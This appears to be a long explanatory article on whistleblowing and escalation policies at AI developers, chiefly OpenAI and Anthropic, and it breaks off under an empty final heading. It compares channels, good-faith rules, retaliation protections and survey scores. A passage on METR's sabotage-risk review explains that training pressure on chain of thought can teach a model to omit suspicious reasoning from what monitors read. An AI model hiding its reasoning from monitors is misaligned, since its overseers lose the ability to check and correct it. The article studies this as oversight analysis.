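# Internal whistleblowing and escalation rules at AI developers, and whether they judge staff by procedure or by the harm at stake

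## What internal reporting rules are and how AI developers came to publish them

Internal reporting rules, which many companies call a whistleblowing policy, set out how people who work for a company can raise a concern about wrongdoing or danger there. A typical policy lists the internal channels for raising a concern, such as a manager, a compliance team or an anonymous hotline. It also defines which people and subjects it covers, describes who reviews a report, and forbids retaliation, which means treating someone badly for raising a concern. Companies in many industries have such rules, mostly with fraud and harassment in mind. Staff at AI developers also use them to make misconduct reports, meaning reports that someone broke a law or a company rule. But they also have AI safety concerns, meaning concerns that a model, a product or a decision could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke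 a rule.

Outsiders depend on staff for much of what they know about these risks. A developer trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, and may use it internally during that time, so an employee can notice a dangerous ability or a skipped test well before any customer or regulator could. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that many of the industry's safety standards are voluntary, and that the public can probably learn only from insiders whether a company applies them. Current and former staff made a similar claim about themselves in the 2024 "Right to Warn" open letter.

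Some evidence from other industries suggests that insiders find what others miss. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff who want to raise concerns, cites two studies in its campaign text *AI Companies*. In a survey of more than 1,200 companies by the compliance firm EQS, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct traced over 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American firms found that firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer material lawsuits. Both results concern lawbreaking and money, and the second is a correlation. It is less certain that they carry over to AI safety concerns, because an auditor can check whether an invoice is false, while two competent researchers may disagree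 about whether the same test results show that a model is dangerous.

### The routes open to a worried employee

Staff first raise most concerns in ordinary discussion, with a manager or in a research meeting or launch review. OpenAI (2026) asks staff to start this way with AI safety concerns in its current Raising Concerns Policy, reasoning that judging them takes a lot of context. If discussion fails, the employee can make a formal internal report to a compliance team or a hotline. The recipients may then escalate the report, which means passing it to people with more authority, as high as the board.

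Outside the company, the employee can report to an authority, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the California Attorney General in the United States. Such a report is often a protected disclosure, meaning that the law or the company's own policy forbids punishing the employee for it. An employee who is unsure whether a concern is sound may prefer to ask an outside expert first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes Third Opinion, a service AIWI runs for this purpose. The employee anonymously puts a question to independent experts, whom the employee and AIWI choose together. The question must not reveal confidential information, because giving company information to someone the company has not approved to receive it is an unauthorised disclosure, even if that person is well qualified.

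An employee can also go to the press. A reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually come to a journalist as a last resort, after raising the matter informally more than once and then trying the official channel. Journalists do not meet the people whose managers fixed the problem, so this is evidence about those who reach the press, not about how often internal channels fail. Finally, the employee can resign. A hostile manager then no longer has power over them, but they can no longer observe the problem, and they generally remain bound by their confidentiality agreement.

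Whistleblowers mostly report to their company first. Three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had done so, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and AIWI expects the share at AI companies to be at least as high. It also cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI treats this figure as a serious warning about reporting internally. But if most people report internally first, they will make up most retaliation cases even if the internal route is no more dangerous than any other. The gap between three-quarters and nine-tenths may reflect extra danger, but it is a poor measure of it because the first figure describes award winners and the second describes retaliation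 cases.

### Two ways to judge what the employee did

Suppose an engineer finds that a model due for release next week gives usable instructions for contaminating a town's water supply. Her manager says the launch team knows. Unconvinced, she emails the test logs to a university water-safety specialist whom the company has not approved to see them.

Her employer could apply a procedural test, judging an act by whether it used the permitted channel, recipient and form. She fails this test, and would fail it even if the logs had shown only spelling mistakes. Her employer could instead apply a harm test, judging an act by how serious and how likely the harm it addressed was. She then does well if the instructions in the logs would have worked, and badly if any chemist could see that they were nonsense. A colleague who reports spelling mistakes through the hotline passes the procedural test but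 gets very little credit under the harm test.

Real rules consider both procedure and the harm at stake. Most policies protect only reports made in good faith, which roughly means that the employee reasonably believes the concern may be true or needs attention. This condition depends on her grounds for concern rather than on which form she filled in. Depending on the rule, the harm at stake may determine whether she is protected from dismissal, or only how quickly someone reads her report.

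An employee who misjudges the rules can lose their job and their unvested equity. Most American staff work at will, so the employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. Much of the pay at AI companies is equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years, and someone who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested part. A policy against retaliation does not necessarily protect them. As AIWI points out, such a policy creates no enforceable right unless the company states one explicitly and does not disclaim it in the employment contract, and standard at-will clauses typically preserve management's full discretion.

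### From three pages to thirteen

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. In May, a public dispute broke out over exit agreements that made departing employees' vested equity conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. In July, insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators, but OpenAI denied ever barring such approaches. In October, it became the first major AI developer to publish its internal reporting rules, the three-page "Raising Concerns Policy" (OpenAI, 2024). Given the timing, Transformer wondered how much of the policy was public relations.

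For more than a year, no other company followed OpenAI in publishing its policy. In July 2025 AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign addresses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, and grades them only on transparency. At Level 0 a company says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the full text, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and no company had reached Level 2.

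AIWI argues that AI developers should publish their internal reporting policies, partly because of what staff told it. In its interviews, a large share of current and former insiders did not know or did not understand their own company's system, and one respondent to its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask. An organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers may well attract the more worried employees, so these responses are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The other main argument is that companies lose nothing by publishing, since a reporting policy contains procedures and legal guarantees but no trade secrets. Heineken, Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML all publish theirs, and in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% also published statistics on their cases. AI developers' own arguments against publication are hard to find. They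 may fear that a published promise is easier to quote in court, but that is a guess.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, although AIWI had offered it help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. AIWI welcomed the publication as the first made without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. It seems right about the scandal but generous about the regulator, because less than three months earlier California had enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier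 Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes whistleblower protections and which Anthropic had supported. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), also gives publishing the whistleblower policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. AIWI had better grounds for praising Anthropic's commitment to monitor how the policy works and to have it reviewed internally and externally, which no other frontier developer had made publicly.

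On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one that, for the first time, made AI safety concerns a separate category. Announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) repeated that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which remains prohibited unless the disclosure is protected. AIWI had sent the company thirteen recommendations on the old policy. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new policy wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It is unclear how much the campaign influenced the revision, since OpenAI told AIWI that the work was already under way when the recommendations arrived. AIWI also called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. This is true of the published policies, but there were only two, and one was deliberately partial.

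Still, the companies have not consistently supported whistleblowing. In its report on the revision, The Information noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that those laws could expose trade secrets.

### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. It also sends them a survey that includes sixteen questions on whistleblowing, which is the closest outsiders can get to seeing the rules that companies keep private.

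In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of eight companies, OpenAI, had a public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published its policy later that month. Google ticked "public policy" in its survey answers and pointed to its code of conduct, which lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. It added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The institute did not count the code as a whistleblowing policy, but its president, Max Tegmark, named Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress when he spoke to Fortune (2025). The two judgements are compatible if he meant what Google disclosed in the survey.

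In its survey answers from summer 2025, xAI described a private policy that did not allow anonymous reporting and required management to approve an investigation before it began. In the winter edition, xAI reported that anonymous reporting was possible and that investigators could act on their own. It also said the policy covered only violations of law, whereas its summer list had included credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them. xAI may have rewritten the policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. The survey can show that the answers changed, but outsiders cannot tell why without the policy's text.

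The same caution applies to the scores. For policy quality, where items are scored up to 10, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, practically a tie, although only OpenAI's policy was public at the time. OpenAI scored 3 on whom the policy protects, while the other two scored 10, because its survey answer covered current employees and contractors but left out groups such as former employees and suppliers. Google ranked first here but among the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems, cited by AIWI. Both results could be right, since an average below 5 was enough to lead the AI companies and the Dutch evaluation compared a wider range of companies.

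The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Meta answered the survey, after being the only American company not to answer in the winter, and xAI did not. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, but each of the seven reviewers chooses how to weight them, so the grade is only a rough guide to how a company handles whistleblowing.

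| Company | Text of the policy public? | Policy quality, late 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024; revised January 2026 | 4.8 | C |
| Anthropic | In part, since December 2025 (RSP breaches only) | 4.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No, as of January 2026; code of conduct only | 4.9 | C− |
| Meta | No, as of January 2026 | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | No, as of January 2026 | 1.0 | F |
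| Mistral | No, or only fragments, as of December 2025 | no score | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found, late 2025 | 0.5 | D− |
| Z.ai | None found, late 2025 | 0.0 | F |
| DeepSeek | None found, late 2025 | 0.0 | F |

The reviewers urged the three Chinese companies to establish and publicise a policy. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable in quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They may have been thinking of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting her book about the company.

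As of early October 2026, two of the six companies in AIWI's campaign have published a policy, one of them only in part. There is no confirmed publication by Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The most recent dated statements that they had not published come from AIWI, on 27 January 2026 for the first three and 18 December 2025 for Mistral. Any of the four may have quietly published a policy since then.

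## How a concern is reported, reviewed and closed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that describe how a report is handled, from the first message to the final reply. OpenAI's rules are in its January 2026 policy, and Anthropic's are in its RSP and its policy on RSP breaches, both revised in February 2026.

Suppose the engineer who found instructions for contaminating a water supply in a model due for release next week reports the problem internally instead of emailing someone outside the company.

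### Misconduct reports at OpenAI

OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. It defines misconduct as conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. Its examples include fraud, harassment, failing to keep records that a legal case requires, and intentional violations of its AI policies. Personal conflicts between colleagues do not count unless they involve a legal or policy violation. OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct even if they are unsure whether it qualifies.

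An employee can take such a report to a manager, HR, Legal, the security investigators, Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance manages the Integrity Line and oversees the review of reports. Contract workers whose concern does not involve OpenAI's employees should go to their own employer first, except in an emergency. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it sends any follow-up questions through the hotline. These measures do not help much if the content of the report identifies the person who wrote it. For example, if only four people have seen a test log, anyone who reads a report about it can narrow the writer down to those people.

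OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. An investigation team, often working with HR, leads the review of any credible allegation of a legal or policy violation. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. After discussing the findings with HR and others who need to know, the investigator takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

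OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the initial report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and contacts them again once it has resolved the issue. In cases such as harassment, discrimination or retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

These deadlines are loose. OpenAI only aims to meet the two-day limit, and an update after 30 days may simply be that the investigation continues, with no date by which it has to end. Still, OpenAI had previously committed to less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the companies' survey answers from that November, in which OpenAI answered "None" on timelines. OpenAI's new policy is still well short of the most demanding option on the form, which was a final outcome within 90 days,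 with a right to go to the board and to regulators if the company missed a deadline.

### AI safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that one of its models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include misleading outputs, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), weak safeguards against known misuse and risks from new capabilities. The engineer's finding fits this definition whether or not anyone broke a rule.

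She has already tried the ordinary discussion that OpenAI prefers, and can now escalate to Compliance directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance and subject experts then check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, Compliance can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and end the review. Otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders on model safety. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

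The investigator of a misconduct report asks whether someone broke a rule, and the reviewers of a safety concern ask who made the decision and what they knew. Neither process requires anyone to determine whether the model is too dangerous to release.

How much this matters depends on what went wrong. Suppose the launch team had read only a one-line summary of the engineer's tests. The decision makers then lacked information, and the review should get the full logs to them. This is valuable because bad news can easily lose its detail on the way up a large company. Suppose instead that the launch team read every page of the logs, judged that an output filter would block most such requests, and approved the release. Because the right people decided with sufficient information, Compliance can end the review without anyone having checked whether the filter blocks enough. In practice, an expert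 who noticed a dangerous mistake would probably point it out, and Compliance could decide that a team that misunderstood the logs was not really informed. Reviewers may do these things, but the engineer cannot count on it.

She also cannot count on an answer before the release. The deadlines for misconduct reports do not apply to safety concerns. Compliance is responsible for helping to ensure "timely consideration", and it tells the employee when the review has concluded. The policy does not pause a release while a review is open, and it sets no level of danger at which Compliance must go to the board. Reviewers may well escalate a possible mass poisoning further than a biased chatbot, but OpenAI leaves this to their judgement.

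It may even be unclear which process applies. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for and manages severe risks. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer's colleagues skipped a required test, the process therefore seems to depend on whether they did so on purpose, which she probably doesn't know. Finding out takes interviews and documents, and OpenAI describes using these only in misconduct investigations. Compliance has a role in both processes, so it can presumably move a case from one to the other, but OpenAI does not explain when it would.

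### Why OpenAI does not investigate safety concerns formally

OpenAI treats safety concerns differently partly because judging them requires context. People can also disagree about them in good faith, so OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction. Elsewhere in the policy, it asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI writes, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong.

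This makes sense. A compliance officer can establish whether someone deleted a file but is not qualified to judge whether a filter is good enough. A formal investigation also tends to need a suspect. If every dispute about a launch led to an investigation, researchers would start to hear objections as accusations, and some would stop objecting.

However, these reasons support an informal review by experts, which OpenAI already offers. They do not explain why the experts should consider only who made the decision and what they knew. Experts could ask whether the decision was right without investigating anyone. OpenAI may fear that this would let people who are not responsible for the product decide a second time whether to launch it. That fear would be reasonable, but OpenAI does not make this argument.

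Outsiders have judged the substance of a safety decision at least once, after the developer gave them the context they needed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that a developer lets examine its models or safety practices. It read the unredacted report, requested more evidence and criticised several steps in the reasoning, but agreed with the conclusion.

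But the review ran from 20 August to 28 October, and the engineer's model is due to be released next week. METR was also assessing a written argument that Anthropic had prepared for the review, and an employee's complaint would rarely be as well organized.

### Reports of RSP breaches at Anthropic

If the engineer worked at Anthropic, she would first have to choose a channel. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices that it updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three main channels for AI safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. Anthropic mentions confidentiality protections for all three, but its published policy covers only the anonymous channel.

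She may not have found a breach, because the RSP does not forbid every dangerous output. In it, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the risks of its models and the safeguards against them. It also commits to keeping its safeguards in line with that description, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. If Anthropic had switched off a filter described in the latest Risk Report and told no one, she could report a possible breach. If the filter is running as described and the instructions still get through, she may have found a serious danger but no breach, and would have to use the forum or the emergency system.

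Anthropic mentions only the RSP when it publicly describes the anonymous channel, so employees also cannot tell from that description whether to use the channel for a suspected breach of the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic has had this framework since December 2025 and uses it to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It covers some risks for which the RSP currently sets no threshold, such as cyberattacks. One of Anthropic's unpublished policies may cover reports about breaches of the framework.

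Anthropic's revised noncompliance policy also separates informal outreach from reports. An employee can ask a question or test a suspicion without starting a case, which probably makes it easier to speak up early. But Anthropic's duties to investigate, document and inform the board apply to reports, so an employee who mentions a problem informally and thinks she has reported it may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has opened.

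By default, a formal report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of the RSP. The RSO also approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the RSP and, together with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate. This creates a conflict of interest because, unless the employee chooses otherwise, a report that Anthropic released a model in breach of the RSP goes to someone who probably approved the release.

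Anthropic reduces this problem by promising staff, in the current RSP from July 2026, a choice of recipients that includes at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient will be a member of the board. The December 2025 policy, as AIWI described it, sent such reports to Anthropic's President. The new rule is better because it guarantees that a director sees the report, but the director doesn't have to be independent, so an executive with a seat on the board would be enough. It is also unclear whether a complaint about a release the RSO approved counts as a complaint about the RSO's conduct. An employee worried about this can report to the executive who does not report to the RSO.

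Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document each report and its findings, and take proportionate corrective action if the investigation substantiates the breach. It sets no deadline in days. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it promptly notifies the board and may also inform the public.

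At Anthropic, the seriousness of the harm matters only after an investigation has found a breach. A breach that endangers people requires notice before the next quarterly update, but a trivial one can wait. Dangers that involve no breach don't trigger this early notice, and neither do alarming reports still under investigation, although the recipient is free to call a director.

Anthropic also instructs staff to leave sensitive technical details out of their reports, presumably for security. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool, where instructions for poisoning a reservoir should not be stored. The engineer could describe the problem in general terms and tell the investigator where to find the logs. This works well if the investigator can open them and ask her questions, but a report from someone who stays anonymous and never checks for a reply may be unconvincing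 without the missing details.

### Objections that reach Anthropic's board without a report

Staff at Anthropic have another way to get a concern to the board. Before approving a Risk Report, Anthropic collects internal feedback on the draft, including on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the RSO later send this feedback and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. An employee who thinks Anthropic has followed every rule but still underestimated a danger can say so in this feedback. Because the process runs every three to six months, it suits a long-standing worry much better than a concern about a launch next week.

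This route also depends on what staff are allowed to read. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises this for at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This is understandable, but Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the unredacted report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

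About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedural commitments in the RSP. Anthropic says this check covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". It could therefore pass the check even if an investigator handled the engineer's report promptly and documented it but reached a foolish conclusion. Anthropic separately plans outside reviews of the reasoning in its Risk Reports, but it commits to them only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model.

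### What staff can report and what counts as good faith

The published rules contain three processes.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | A broken law or policy, or danger in the workplace | Possible harm from a model, product or service | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Who receives it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or hotline | Compliance or hotline, preferably after discussion | RSO by default, or another executive |
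| Question for the reviewers | Did someone break a rule? | Did the right people have sufficient information? | Did Anthropic depart from the RSP? |
| Investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | Informal review | Yes |
| Time limits | Acknowledgement in 2 business days (an aim), update in 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| When the board hears | Possibly, if serious | Possibly | Every quarter; promptly if substantiated and material |

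OpenAI accepts concerns about almost any harm but does not formally investigate them, while Anthropic investigates only possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the engineer's colleagues followed every rule but misjudged the danger, neither company's published policy entitles her to an investigation of their judgment.

Anthropic's unpublished policies may go further. It told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken, as well as pressure to suppress concerns and misleading statements about what its AI can do. OpenAI reported covering all of these except misleading statements. Anthropic's staff may have a good process for safety concerns in general that outsiders cannot read.

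Both companies protect reports made in good faith. For OpenAI, that means the employee reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs further attention. She does not have to be right, and the danger can be small. But for a safety concern, her belief must also be about how the company is handling the danger. If the launch team gave the engineer a long and careful answer, OpenAI could argue that she had no reasonable basis for thinking the concern needed more attention, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. She would have a strong claim to good faith if the team had ignored her, even if the instructions turned out to be harmless.

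OpenAI treats a report as made in bad faith if the employee knows it is false or misleading. An employee who sincerely holds an unreasonable belief meets neither this definition nor the definition of good faith, and OpenAI does not explain whether it would protect them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all told the institute that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and do not require certainty. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what the employee must have reason to believe. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reports of possible noncompliance with the RSP, so evidence that a model is dangerous helps mainly if it also suggests that Anthropic departed from the RSP. At OpenAI, evidence of danger is directly relevant. Neither company gives an employee with weak evidence more protection when the possible harm is enormous.

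OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment, such as isolating someone for raising a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, or a single report would make an employee immune to criticism. But a vindictive manager could use it to defend a retaliatory bad review, so a good procedure for investigating retaliation claims is important. In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Google reported having a documented one, while OpenAI reported only defined penalties for people who retaliate. None of the companies reported specific remedies for the victim, such as compensation or getting the job back.

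### How AIWI assessed the policies

Of the eight recommendations AIWI found wholly or partly met, it considered three especially important. OpenAI gave Compliance the central role, created the separate category for AI safety concerns and introduced timelines. AIWI had criticised the Legal team's control under the old policy. Compliance's new role matters because a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, which may differ from that of the person reporting a concern.

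AIWI was too generous about OpenAI's timelines, which are all in the misconduct procedure. An employee who reports a safety concern can still hear nothing until a message at the end, even though AIWI had warned that long silences after a report do harm. The check for retaliation after a case closes is also optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" do one.

AIWI's criticisms are better supported. It could not tell from the policy how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. It found no appeal for employees who disagree with an outcome, and no way for them to take a case directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The lack of these options is a particular problem for safety concerns, because Compliance can end a review on the ground that the right people are handling the matter, when the employee may think those people are the problem. AIWI also found nothing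 on how OpenAI monitors the system or whether it regularly reports on it to the board. It listed several duties under SB 53 that the policy does not mention, such as monthly updates to the reporter.

At OpenAI, confidentiality depends on where an employee works. For staff in the European Union, the company promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. For everyone else, it promises to share information only with people who strictly need to know. AIWI pointed out that staff outside the EU cannot tell whether the consent rule also applies to them.

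OpenAI's survey answers fill some of these gaps, although they describe the system before the revision. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function could start investigations on its own, even of senior management, and could bring in outside experts without approval. But when asked how the function gets technical expertise, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult internal AI experts, not a budget for hiring external ones without management's approval. Both answers can be true if Compliance may call an outside expert but needs management's approval to pay them. The answers suggest that the experts who review a safety concern are usually OpenAI's own staff, which AIWI had been unable to determine.

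In its known response, OpenAI said its revision was already under way but did not address the remaining gaps. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, and planned to ask the company about this before publishing a full evaluation.

AIWI has been more tentative about Anthropic. In its first comments on the December 2025 policy, it found it confusing how the policy relates to Anthropic's other, unpublished policies. It also wanted to know how far the policy covers research partners, and on what legal basis Anthropic treats internal reports about the RSP as protected from retaliation. The February revision improves oversight somewhat by giving the board quarterly updates on what staff report. AIWI found no equivalent in OpenAI's policy.

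### How often staff use the channels

A well-written policy is of little use if staff do not trust it. The results AIWI wants companies to publish therefore include reporters' satisfaction with the process and the share of reports that are anonymous, which is a sign of how much staff trust the system. Anthropic's board now gets quarterly updates on RSP reports, so the company should be able to publish at least a yearly total with little extra work.

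During its review of the sabotage risk report, METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied in October 2025 that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. This is the company's own statement, and it covers only sabotage risks, so it does not show how many reports Anthropic received about the RSP as a whole. The lack of reports may be good news, but it could also mean that staff solved their problems in conversation or did not trust the channel.

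METR's review also describes a mistake by Anthropic that did not surface through a noncompliance report. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone hid this. The people who knew about the training may never have seen the claim, or may not have considered a wrong estimate a breach of the RSP.

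METR had tried to involve staff in catching such errors. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. It also arranged to interview some employees privately, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

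## What the rules say about staff who act outside the channels

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to punish staff for raising concerns in good faith through the internal channels. They promise much less to an employee who sends test logs to an outside expert or stops a launch without permission. Of the two, only OpenAI has published a list of the unauthorised acts it counts as misconduct. Anthropic presumably has similar rules in its unpublished policies.

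### The acts OpenAI counts as misconduct

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to raise AI safety concerns. It also lists offences such as fraud, bribery and bullying, and a worried employee could easily commit several others on the list. One is unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media. Another is taking company documents outside OpenAI's IT system, which OpenAI classes as theft unless the law protects it. The security offences include improper system access, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data and using alternative communication channels without authorisation. The business records offences also include using unapproved channels, as well as failing to keep records for a legal case.

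The engineer who emailed her test logs to a university water-safety specialist would have broken at least two of these rules by disclosing confidential information and taking documents outside the company's systems. If she had used a private messaging app, she would probably have broken a third. All three rules apply no matter how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI's two mentions of unapproved channels suggest that the rule exists because its security team cannot check what leaves the company through a private app and its lawyers cannot preserve messages that delete themselves. These are ordinary corporate worries, but the wording is broad enough to cover a work message with no secrets in it. The policy also does not name the approved apps. After dismissing three safety researchers in 2026, OpenAI said it had not approved the encrypted app Signal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats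 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story.

Rules on access can also protect the public. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects that developers of AI able to automate the work of top research teams will need to stop insiders, even the chief executive, from getting around internal usage rules. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. An engineer who bypasses a control to prevent a disaster may at first look like someone stealing a model, so companies have good reason to forbid the bypass, though that doesn't justify ignoring her explanation afterwards.

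OpenAI asks staff to report even suspected misconduct, so a colleague who notices the engineer's email is supposed to report her, and OpenAI promises to protect that colleague from retaliation. Her email could then lead to a formal investigation, while the danger she wrote about might get only an informal review.

OpenAI also seems to treat carelessness about safety policies more leniently than carelessness with restricted data. It lists violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if they are intentional, but it adds no such condition for mishandling restricted data. A researcher who forgets a required test would therefore seem to be in less trouble than one who accidentally shares a restricted file. This may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI elsewhere defines misconduct as any conduct that violates company policy. The company may also forgive both in practice. Its research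 leaders promised in October 2026 to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But an employee who deliberately sends logs to an expert, even for good reasons, has not made that kind of mistake.

### Whether a serious danger excuses a breach

Outside the European Union, no clause in OpenAI's policy makes the seriousness of the harm a defence to misconduct or a reason for a lighter penalty. In the policy's opening paragraphs, OpenAI says staff should speak up about serious health and safety risks, but a serious danger does not give them a wider choice of people to tell.

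The engineer could reply that OpenAI promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and that it defines good faith by what she believes, not by whom she tells. This is a fair reading of one paragraph, but it fits badly with the rest of the policy, where OpenAI asks staff to use the channels it describes and lists media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI could also say that it punished her for sending the logs, not for worrying about them. If that was the real reason, the punishment would not be retaliation as the company defines it.

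The harm could still affect her punishment. OpenAI's policy sets no fixed penalty for a leak, and the investigator and a manager decide the outcome together. A sensible manager might give a warning to someone who had exposed a real risk of mass poisoning and dismiss someone who had leaked a product launch for fun, but the policy does not require the manager to consider the difference. The employee handbooks and other internal policies that OpenAI refers to may give more guidance.

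The exception is in an appendix for EU member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. There, OpenAI explains that EU law may protect people who go to the media or a civil society organisation in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. The law may also protect them if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

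Only the condition about danger depends on the harm at stake, and an employee who meets it does not have to try the hotline first. But OpenAI is summarising the law here rather than adding protections of its own. The EU section of its policy concerns possible breaches of EU law, so if a model is dangerous but legal, an employee in Europe may be no better protected than one in San Francisco.

### What staff can do without permission

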